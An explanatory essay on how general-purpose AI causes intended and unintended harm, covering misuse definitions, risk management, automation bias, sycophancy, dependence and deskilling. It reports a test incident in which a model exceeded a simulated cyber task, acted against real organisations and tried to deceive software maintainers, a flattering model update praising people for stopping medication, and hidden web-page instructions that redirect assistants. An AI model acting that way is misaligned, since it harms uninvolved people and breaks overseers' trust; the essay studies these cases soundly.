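# Intended and unintended harms from general-purpose AI, and why misuse is hard to identify in advance

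## General-purpose AI and the basic terms of risk

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People come to harm through these systems both when someone intends it and when everyone involved means well. Two invented cases involving the same chatbot show how different these kinds of harm can be.

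A man who takes the blood thinner warfarin hurts his back and asks a chatbot which painkiller to buy. It recommends ibuprofen and gives a dose, but doesn't warn him that taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Ten days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. A fraudster asks the same chatbot for a courteous letter from a bank's bereavement team, asking the next of kin to confirm the dead person's account details. He posts it to forty families whose names he found in death notices, and three of them write back and lose money.

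Nobody intended the man to bleed, and he was harmed because the chatbot gave him a bad answer. The fraudster did intend harm, and used a good answer to cause it. Real banks send such letters every day, and a bank clerk could have asked for the same text. More accurate answers would therefore address the man's case but do nothing for the forty families, and might even make the letter slightly better. It is harder than these two cases suggest to decide where intention begins and how to treat carelessness.

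### One system, many tasks

A spam filter, by contrast, would have been no use to the man with the sore back or the fraudster. It takes in an email and gives it one of two labels. It can let junk through or hide a message the recipient wanted, and its maker can measure how often it makes each error before selling it. A spammer might probe the filter to learn what gets past it, but there are few other ways to misuse it.

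The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, makes the same distinction. It defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can do a variety of tasks "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". This breadth comes from how developers make them. In the first stage of training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. The model learns to handle both bereavement letters and painkillers from the same examples, without anyone writing a rule for either. Researchers have tried to remove a single dangerous ability from a finished model through further training, but the techniques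 are still fragile and can damage other abilities.

General-purpose AI includes more than chatbots, and whether a system qualifies is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues include image generators and some robot controllers. They also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt it to several different problems in biology, though many readers would call it specialized.

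Economists used a similar phrase long before chatbots existed. *General purpose technologies* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, applied it to the few inventions that seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. These technologies spread through many sectors, keep improving, and make invention more productive in the sectors that adopt them, a property the paper called "innovational complementarities". The electric motor, for instance, gave factory owners cheaper power and let them design better factories. The economists' term describes a technology's effect on economies, whereas "general-purpose AI" describes what a single model can do, and a very versatile model could still contribute less to growth than expected. The economic concept is useful for studying harm because the division of labour is similar. The firm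 that makes the motor does not design the factories, and people it does not know do much of the work of finding uses, good and bad.

A great many people now use general-purpose AI, but nobody knows exactly how many. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The true number is probably lower, because OpenAI acknowledged in its own research that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out. Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, but the two figures shouldn't be added, since one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people must use both. Use also varies between countries. On evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population used AI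 in some countries, and probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises OpenAI's 2025 research on how people use ChatGPT. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, while information seeking and writing each made up about 24%. Tutoring alone accounted for roughly a tenth of all messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) shows that these were still the three leading uses in August 2026, while work with images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. These figures cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves and, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), probably understate business and technical use.

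Broad categories like these hide most of the variety in how people use AI. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common work tasks made up only 19% of conversations on the Claude website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Part of that fall came from programmers moving to a different Anthropic product, so it exaggerates how fast use is broadening. The 19% share is more informative than the fall, because it means about four in five conversations were about something outside the top ten. Individual use seems to broaden too. Six months after signing up, people use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, although OpenAI has an interest in saying so. The categories also don't distinguish the two invented cases from ordinary use, since the painkiller question would be classed as practical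 guidance or information and the bereavement letter as writing.

### From developer to deployer to user

The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user uses that product. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI developed GPT-5, which is a model, and also runs ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. Often the developer and deployer are separate. A pharmacy chain might put a chat assistant on its website that runs on another firm's model, and most of its customers would not know which firm built the model.

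Each party knows things that the others do not. The developer knows what data went into the model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. It keeps much of this to itself, sometimes for good commercial reasons. Only the user knows what he wants the answer for, while the pharmacy knows its customers and may have his warfarin prescription on file, which the developer does not have.

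The developer and the deployer often don't see what happens afterwards. A doctor who treats the bleeding stomach may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The bank's fraud department collects the letters but cannot see the conversation that produced them. Bengio and colleagues say that the companies along this chain share little information, which makes it hard to tell which risks are likely or serious.

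How much the developer can see also depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights to itself, and everyone else uses the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. These requests pass through computers that the developer or its hosting partner controls, so the developer can scan them, block some of the answers and close the accounts of people it catches breaking the rules. But if a fraudster uses a small company's letter-writing app, the developer may see only a stream of requests from that company, with no way to tell its customers apart.

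Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. When a fraudster runs one on his own computer, no one else can see how he uses it. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. Running a model privately also has legitimate uses, such as letting a hospital keep patient records in the building. Open-weight models also matter a great deal to researchers and small firms that could never afford to train their own.

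### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage done, a hazard is a possible source of damage, and risk is the likelihood of damage combined with its severity. If a postman slips on an icy front step and breaks his wrist, the ice is the hazard and the broken wrist is the harm. The risk depends on more than the ice, including how many people cross the step each morning and how old they are, so the same patch of ice is much riskier outside a care home than behind a locked gate.

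The usual shorthand for combining likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

expected harm = number of occasions × chance of harm on each occasion × severity of the harm

The formula gives the same value to a thousand losses of $100 as to a single loss of $100,000. Many people would not consider these equal, so risk managers often plot likelihood and severity on separate axes of a grid.

For the man with the sore back, the hazard is the chatbot's tendency to produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. General-purpose AI differs from most products in how many occasions it has to cause harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten million of the 2.5 billion daily messages in the United Nations University's title puts somebody in hospital. That would be 250 people a day. A tester who tried ten thousand messages before release would have about a 99.9% chance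 of seeing no such message.

These terms fit the fraud less well. Its hazard is presumably the chatbot's ability to write a convincing letter, but customers pay for that ability, whereas nobody has a use for ice on a step. Likelihood also works differently when a person decides whether the harm happens. Fraudsters respond to safeguards by switching to another model or trick, while ice does not move next door when someone salts a step, so last year's frequency of fraud is a weaker guide to next year's. Fraudulent letters also existed long before chatbots, so some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

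### The steps of risk management

Bengio and colleagues find four components in most risk management standards, though the wording differs. Identification means finding and describing the risks. Analysis and evaluation means working out how large each risk is and comparing it with a criterion for what is acceptable. Mitigation means choosing and applying measures to reduce the risk. Governance establishes who is responsible for these steps, who has the authority to delay a release, and who must be told when something goes wrong.

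Someone who notices ice on the front step has identified a risk. Judging whether anyone is likely to fall, and how badly, is assessment, and putting down salt is mitigation. The household also needs to agree whose job it is to check each morning, which is governance. Bengio and colleagues accordingly place governance at the centre of a cycle in which the other three components repeat.

Risk analysis can assess only the harms that have already been identified. Suppose a developer's staff worry that a new chatbot will give wrong drug advice or write fraudulent emails. They prepare 500 test questions for each risk and decide that a failure rate above 2% would delay the release. The chatbot passes both tests, with failure rates of 1% and 1.5%. Nobody thought of fraudulent letters posted to recently bereaved people, so the letters have no test questions, no failure rate, no limit and no engineer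 assigned to prevent them. The manager who approves the release sees only the two passes and cannot tell whether the letters were checked and found harmless or never considered.

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models, which set out what they will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks as a group give less attention to unlawful surveillance and nonconsensual sexual images, although the second is already a well-documented harm. Most of the frameworks are about catastrophes, and developers usually forbid ordinary crimes in their usage policies, but prohibiting a harm does not measure it. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, is broader. It lists malicious uses such as malware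 and, separately, harm from ordinary use, such as insecure computer code.

Harms that are not on a developer's list usually go unmeasured, but there are exceptions. Developers sometimes pay people to attack a model without a fixed list, an open-ended form of red-teaming that may uncover a danger nobody had named. Some safeguards are also broad enough to stop misuse their designers never considered. For example, a limit on how many letters one account can produce in an hour would slow any fraud that depends on sending many letters. Neither approach tells developers how many harms they still miss. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or only partial access to the model. Reports of real harm can also add items to the list for the next round. In the case of the bereavement letters, someone would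 first have to connect the fraud to the chatbot, and the bank, the families and the developer each know only part of what happened.

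## What makes a harm intended or unintended

A harm is intended if someone aimed at it or accepted it as the means to a goal, and unintended otherwise, even if somebody foresaw it. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to bring about a harmful outcome. By these definitions, the bereavement letter was misuse and the families' losses were intended, while the warfarin patient's bleeding was unintended. Researchers often use other definitions, which affects which cases they count.

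### Three definitions compared

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. They class a risk as intentional when it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and as unintentional when the outcome is unexpected. The examples in their supplement would be classified the same way under almost any definition. Someone who programs an AI to deceive people both expects and wants the deception, while a developer whose system picks up a bias from incomplete data neither expects nor wants the bias. The choice of definition starts to matter when a person expects a harm but doesn't want it.

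Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, follow earlier work in defining misuse by the user's aim, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that the word "harmful" depends on values. For example, a government may describe scanning faces in the street as policing when the people it scans consider it persecution. They try to keep to cases that large parts of society would consider harmful, so their examples don't help much with disputed ones.

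*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse more broadly. A person must use the AI deliberately, for actions that "may cause downstream harm", but need not want or even expect the harm. Taken literally, this would cover the man with the sore back, who deliberately used a chatbot to choose a pill, but the paper separately excludes harm that comes from an AI system's own malfunctions and limitations. It also counts attacks on AI systems as misuse, whatever the motive. That includes an artist who invisibly alters her pictures to spoil any model that trains on them, even if she only wants developers to stop taking her work.

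The definitions give different results for a case from February 2024, when two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people who had died in school shootings. The groups hoped to make the US Congress act on gun violence. Anderljung and Hazell's definition excludes the case because the groups were not trying to harm anyone. Marchal and colleagues include it in their collection of misuse cases. They object that the dead cannot consent to this use of their likeness, though they grant that it may not break any AI company's rules. Under the Repository's wording, the classification would depend on whether the groups expected some harm, such as distress to relatives who heard the recordings.

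A wide definition suits a company's safety team, which usually sees what people did and has to guess why. Marchal and colleagues also had to infer motives, in their case from press reports, and they describe their inferences as educated guesses. A narrow definition is better for deciding whom to punish, since few people would want to put the activists and the fraudster in the same category. Both definitions are workable, but a count of misuse under one is a poor guide to the count under the other. The legal phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" differs from both because it covers uses without ill will.

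### Aiming at a harm and foreseeing it

The fraudster needs the money to leave the families' accounts, so their loss is his means. He doesn't want them to be poor, and would be just as happy if their bank refunded every penny the next day. This is why the definition of intended harm has to include means as well as ends. He may also foresee that the families will feel ashamed of having believed him, but he gains nothing from their shame, so it is a side effect.

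Philosophers have long argued about how much this difference matters. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote in the *Summa Theologiae* that a man who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life. Later writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which permits someone to cause a foreseen harm if the act is acceptable in itself, they intend only the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that people living beside it will die. The other kills the same number of people to terrify their government into surrender. The doctrine can permit the factory raid but never the terror raid. A security researcher who publishes a software flaw so that people can fix it is like the first pilot, since she knows that some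 attackers will read about it too.

It is often hard to say whether a harm is part of the means or a side effect. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a case in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and his companions will drown unless they blast him out with dynamite. If they use the dynamite, they can hardly claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect.

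A firm that knowingly ships a habit-forming chatbot raises the same problem. Suppose its own research finds that 2% of users stay up most of the night talking to the chatbot, and that some of them lose their jobs. If the firm sells monthly subscriptions, it might earn just as much if these people slept normally, and then the lost jobs are a foreseen but unintended side effect. Suppose instead that it sells advertising by the minute, and that its designers look for the replies that make people least able to log off. The lost jobs are still unintended, because the firm gains nothing from them. But it does intend for people to lose control over how long they stay, which is arguably a harm in itself.

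Under the Repository's wording, both firms' harms would be intentional because both firms expected them. People seem to use the word this way too. In an experiment Joshua Knobe published in 2003, people read about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Of these readers, 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Many people would therefore find "unintended" too lenient a word for the subscription firm's harm. But the word describes the firm's aim, and a firm can deserve much blame for harm it didn't aim to cause.

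Criminal law has names for several attitudes between aiming at a harm and having no way to know of it. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Suppose that a pharmacy chain's chat assistant recommends ibuprofen to a man on warfarin, and he bleeds. The manager who launched the assistant might have had any of these attitudes:

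| Attitude to the harm | What the manager did |
|---|---|
| Aimed at it | Wanted this customer hurt and set the assistant to mislead him |
| Foresaw it | Was practically certain that some customers would bleed, and launched anyway to raise sales |
| Was reckless | Knew that the assistant might miss dangerous combinations, and launched without checking |
| Was negligent | Never thought about combinations of drugs, though any competent pharmacist would have |
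| Could not have known | Launched before anyone had discovered that the two drugs interact |

Only the manager who aimed at the harm intended it, and Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse is limited to that case too. The Repository's wording also includes the manager who foresaw the harm, though probably not the reckless one, who thought it possible without quite expecting it. "Unintended" can therefore cover anything from bad luck to near-certain knowledge. These managers need different treatment, because a thorough test before launch would have helped the negligent one, while the one who foresaw the bleeding may already have had the test results.

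A single attack can cause both intended and unintended harm. Suppose a gang uses AI to write malware to shut down one shipping company, and the malware also spreads to a hospital. Something like this happened without AI in 2017, when NotPetya, malware that attackers had spread through Ukrainian accounting software, disrupted companies around the world. The gang misused the AI and intended the shipping company's losses but not the hospital's, though it was probably reckless about those. One has to judge intent separately for each harm. Keeping the gang from getting the malware would have protected the hospital as well.

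Thomas Nagel observed in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people who aim at a harm adjust what they do to make sure it happens. This explains why fraudsters switch tricks when a safeguard stops them. The reckless manager, by contrast, doesn't look for another way to make the customer bleed if a pharmacist catches the bad advice.

### Whose intention counts

The developer, the deployer and the user may want different things, and a harm is intended if any one of them, or an outsider, means to cause it. In the bereavement letter example, the user meant harm. In other cases the user means well but the deployer is a criminal, as with the fraudulent copies of ChatGPT and other chatbots that Marchal and colleagues found in press reports. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page so that an assistant reading the page does something its user never asked for. A filter that searches users'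 messages for bad intentions would not detect the deployer's or the outsider's.

Any test of intent based on expectation works poorly for developers of popular products, because at their scale they can expect almost everything. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were a fraudster, the service would have about 1,200 fraudsters. OpenAI could be practically certain that they existed without knowing who they were. Their frauds would then be an expected outcome of running the service, but it would be odd to say that OpenAI intends them. It is more natural to say, following the doctrine of double effect, that the company foresees some fraud but does not need it, and then to ask whether the benefits justify it. Slattery and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assigning each risk to a human, an AI system or neither, according to how the source that describes it presents it.

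That scheme allows for an AI system that causes harm intentionally, and a test in July 2026 showed why someone might want such a category. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, models went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model acted against a real open-source software project and tried to deceive its maintainers. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access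 and switched off filters that normally block hacking, so these figures are a poor guide to how released products behave.

Nobody at AISI wanted this, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. If the testers were at fault, their fault was closer to negligence than to intent. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

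The model's attitude toward the harm is harder to determine. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often stated that its targets were simulated characters, and gave reasons that the researchers considered invalid. As they added evidence that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test, the model increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody real. But when they let it continue with its task, it attacked as often as before. Other models showed similar gaps between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm preceded the attack in only 11% to 57% of the runs where one occurred. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its way of completing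 the task is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

A person who behaved like this would seem reckless, or perhaps wilfully blind. We usually learn what people know by asking them, but the model's answers did not match its conduct, so it is unclear what it "knew" while it was acting. Some philosophers would say that it knew and intended nothing, because a system with no wants of its own cannot aim at anything. Others, following Daniel Dennett, would say that a system has intentions if treating it as having them is the best way to predict what it will do, as when we predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to capture our queen. On either view, the incident was not misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, because no person used the AI to achieve a harmful outcome.

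Nagel's point about adjustment is more useful for choosing safeguards than a conclusion about machine minds. AISI reports that when the task proved hard, the model kept searching for ways to complete it, and some of those it found involved deceiving people. The chatbot that recommended ibuprofen, by contrast, would not have tried to get around the pharmacist. Anyone trying to contain a model like Mythos 5 probably has to plan as they would against a human intruder, even though nobody involved meant any harm.

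### Harm that comes from many acceptable choices

Some harms do not depend much on any one person's intentions or mistakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that dividing risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before the harm, where somebody misused a system or the system failed. Their main example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how such a harm could arise but is weaker evidence that one did.

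Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that if AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack and escalate first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI taking part in the fighting. They call this kind of risk structural, and suggest asking whether the risk would fall much if one person behaved differently. If it wouldn't, they compare the situation to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

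Marchal and colleagues describe a less dramatic candidate. People use AI to produce cheap books and articles that they can sell or put advertising beside. A single dull guidebook does little damage, and persuading one publisher to stop would change almost nothing, but large numbers of these works could make readers distrust whatever they find online and spend their time checking it.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by braking, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly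 thinking of cutting their unit. On the pharmacy scale this looks like recklessness, but more careful engineers would have faced the same pressures, so it seems right to call the harm both reckless and structural. Structural harm is therefore probably not a third category beside intended and unintended harm. A harm that nobody aimed at is unintended however many people contributed to it, and competition or poverty can push people towards fraud as well as carelessness.

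Zwetsloot and Dafoe want structural thinking to complement the older distinction, which still helps in choosing countermeasures. Marchal and colleagues consider people's motives crucial to that choice, and the measures that Anderljung and Hazell list show why. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into steps that others can interrupt, from getting the necessary capabilities to carrying out the act and causing harm. A developer can check new customers against a list of known scammers, a platform can limit how far a fake picture spreads, and a court can punish whoever made it. None of these measures would have helped the man on warfarin, who needed a better answer. Better engineering might have helped in the Uber case, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe also look to regulation and legal liability, which can change the pressures on every competitor. It is harder to change the pressures on competing countries,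 because no authority stands above them all.

Some measures work whatever the cause of the harm. In AISI's test, a human maintainer reviewed the model's submission and refused to approve it. The maintainer would presumably have refused the same submission from a human attacker.

### How lists of risks divide

Slattery and colleagues had enough information to classify 1,480 of their 1,725 entries by cause. They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the remaining 30%, the source either did not make the intention clear or described something that could happen either way, such as an AI system infringing people's privacy.

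Despite the even split, the entries blame some causes more than others. If we add up Slattery and colleagues' rounded figures, about 23% of entries describe humans who cause harm intentionally and about 20% describe AI systems that cause it unintentionally. Only about 9% describe humans who cause harm unintentionally, such as careless managers. This pattern may reflect how people write lists more than how harm happens. An author describing the warfarin case could blame the chatbot for its answer or the developer for releasing it untested, and Slattery and colleagues would code whichever version they found.

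These are shares of entries in lists, and they don't mean that a third of the harm from AI is intentional. An entry for fraud and an entry for secret messages hidden in AI-generated pictures count equally, even if one harm has a million victims and the other has none. If ten lists mention fraud, it counts ten times, and an author who lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons separately adds three entries, while one who groups them adds one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. They also have not yet tested whether people outside their team would code the entries the same way. Coders seem most likely to disagree about harms that someone expected but did not want, because these are intentional under the Repository's definition, while many readers would take "intentional" to mean deliberate.

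## How well-meant use causes harm

The man on warfarin was harmed because he believed a chatbot's false answer. Well-meant use can also cause harm when the chatbot says nothing false. A chatbot may become a lonely person's only company, or do a student's exercises so well that she learns nothing from them, and both users may be delighted with it.

### Wrong answers that people trust

A wrong answer usually does damage only if nobody corrects it, so the harm depends largely on how well people check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it. The researchers had actually written these figures themselves, without an AI, to control which ones were wrong. Half of the participants only had to say whether each figure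 was correct, while the other half also had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one.

This extra work led people to reject fewer suggestions and miss more errors. But their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%), because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row, which might be expected to make people more careful.

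The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The chatbot's advice about ibuprofen was wrong in a similar way. Nothing in it looked odd, and the man would have needed the knowledge he was asking for to notice the missing warning.

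Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. But fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about attitudes, and attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people better or worse at the task.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. Of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work, and the bias was much weaker in the three other studies that used such experts. Experiments with online workers, who have little reason to care about the answer, may therefore exaggerate how much professionals over-trust machines. These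 results are less reassuring about patients, who care a great deal about the answer but aren't experts.

### Agreement that flatters

Developers refine their models partly with people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This is probably one reason chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A friendly manner seems to make it worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had an AI model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

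In their summary, Ibrahim and colleagues report that models trained to give warm replies had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. The average rise was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen little change. The researchers also trained three of the models to give curt, neutral replies. This mostly did not make them less accurate, so the warmth itself probably caused the additional errors. All five models are now old, and the effect could be larger or smaller in current chatbots.

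On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

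OpenAI's usual automated tests had given good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. It had also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because people generally enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive.

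### Emotional dependence and a calculation of scale

A chatbot is available at any hour and for as long as someone wants to talk. This can comfort a lonely person, but it can also make it easier to stop calling friends, which leaves the person lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and spend less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more.

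It is just as hard to establish the cause when the numbers are much larger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of an acute mental health crisis, specifically psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had had about 700 million weekly users that summer:

700,000,000 users × 0.0007 = 490,000 people

With the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports now, the same share would be 840,000 people.

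These people used ChatGPT and showed signs of a crisis in the same week, but that doesn't mean one caused the other. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so about two million people in a group of 700 million would have it even if none of them had ever used a chatbot. People in crisis may also turn to ChatGPT because no one is awake to talk to. Some of the 490,000 may not have been in crisis at all. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 350,000 false alarms. To find out whether chatbots cause crises, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, or check whether crises become more common after people start using them heavily.

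The calculation is still a useful estimate of how many people each week might be in a state where a careless or flattering reply could do serious damage. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a hundred of them, it would harm 4,900 people a week, and if it persuaded one in a hundred to see a doctor, it would help the same number. Multiplying these figures by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

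### Loss of skill

People keep a skill by practising it, and a tool that does the work for them takes away the practice. Losing the skill matters when the tool is unavailable or when somebody has to notice that it is wrong, but hardly matters otherwise. Few people, for example, miss being able to work out square roots by hand.

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who used a narrow AI tool, not a general-purpose one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced software to point out growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software was active only on some days. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without it by 19 experienced doctors, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The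 share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

Anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share were men, who have more. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could make a large difference to how many adenomas they found. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that other measures should have fallen significantly if the doctors had lost skill, but did not. That objection is only partly convincing. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, but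 the number of all adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also by about a fifth, and this fall narrowly missed statistical significance.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool, and afterwards did no worse than at the start. These results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

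Experiments with general-purpose chatbots have mostly studied learning, and their results conflict. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 to help with twelve fraction problems, then took it away without warning. These participants solved 57% of the next three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. The gap was probably exaggerated, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the first twelve problems, and GPT-5 helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an ability test at the start, the gap narrowed, with scores of 71% and 77%.

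By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

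Participants in the two studies used AI differently, which may explain much of the conflict between the results. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of their AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9% as having it do the work. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of those with access to GPT-5 said they had mainly asked for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants in both experiments chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in learning.

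An earlier experiment in high-school mathematics avoided this problem by varying the tool itself. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes this 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils given unrestricted AI help did worse once it was removed than pupils who had never had it, but a version that guided pupils through the problems largely prevented this loss. Adults' learning can suffer too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers used AI while learning a new programming library. They scored 17% lower on a later quiz than engineers without AI, and did not finish the work significantly faster.

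### Side effects of agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps, for example by running programs and editing files. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on her laptop might lose the only copy of her wedding photographs because the agent deleted the largest files. If the system had only suggested which files to delete, she could have ignored a bad suggestion, but an agent may delete them before she has a chance to look.

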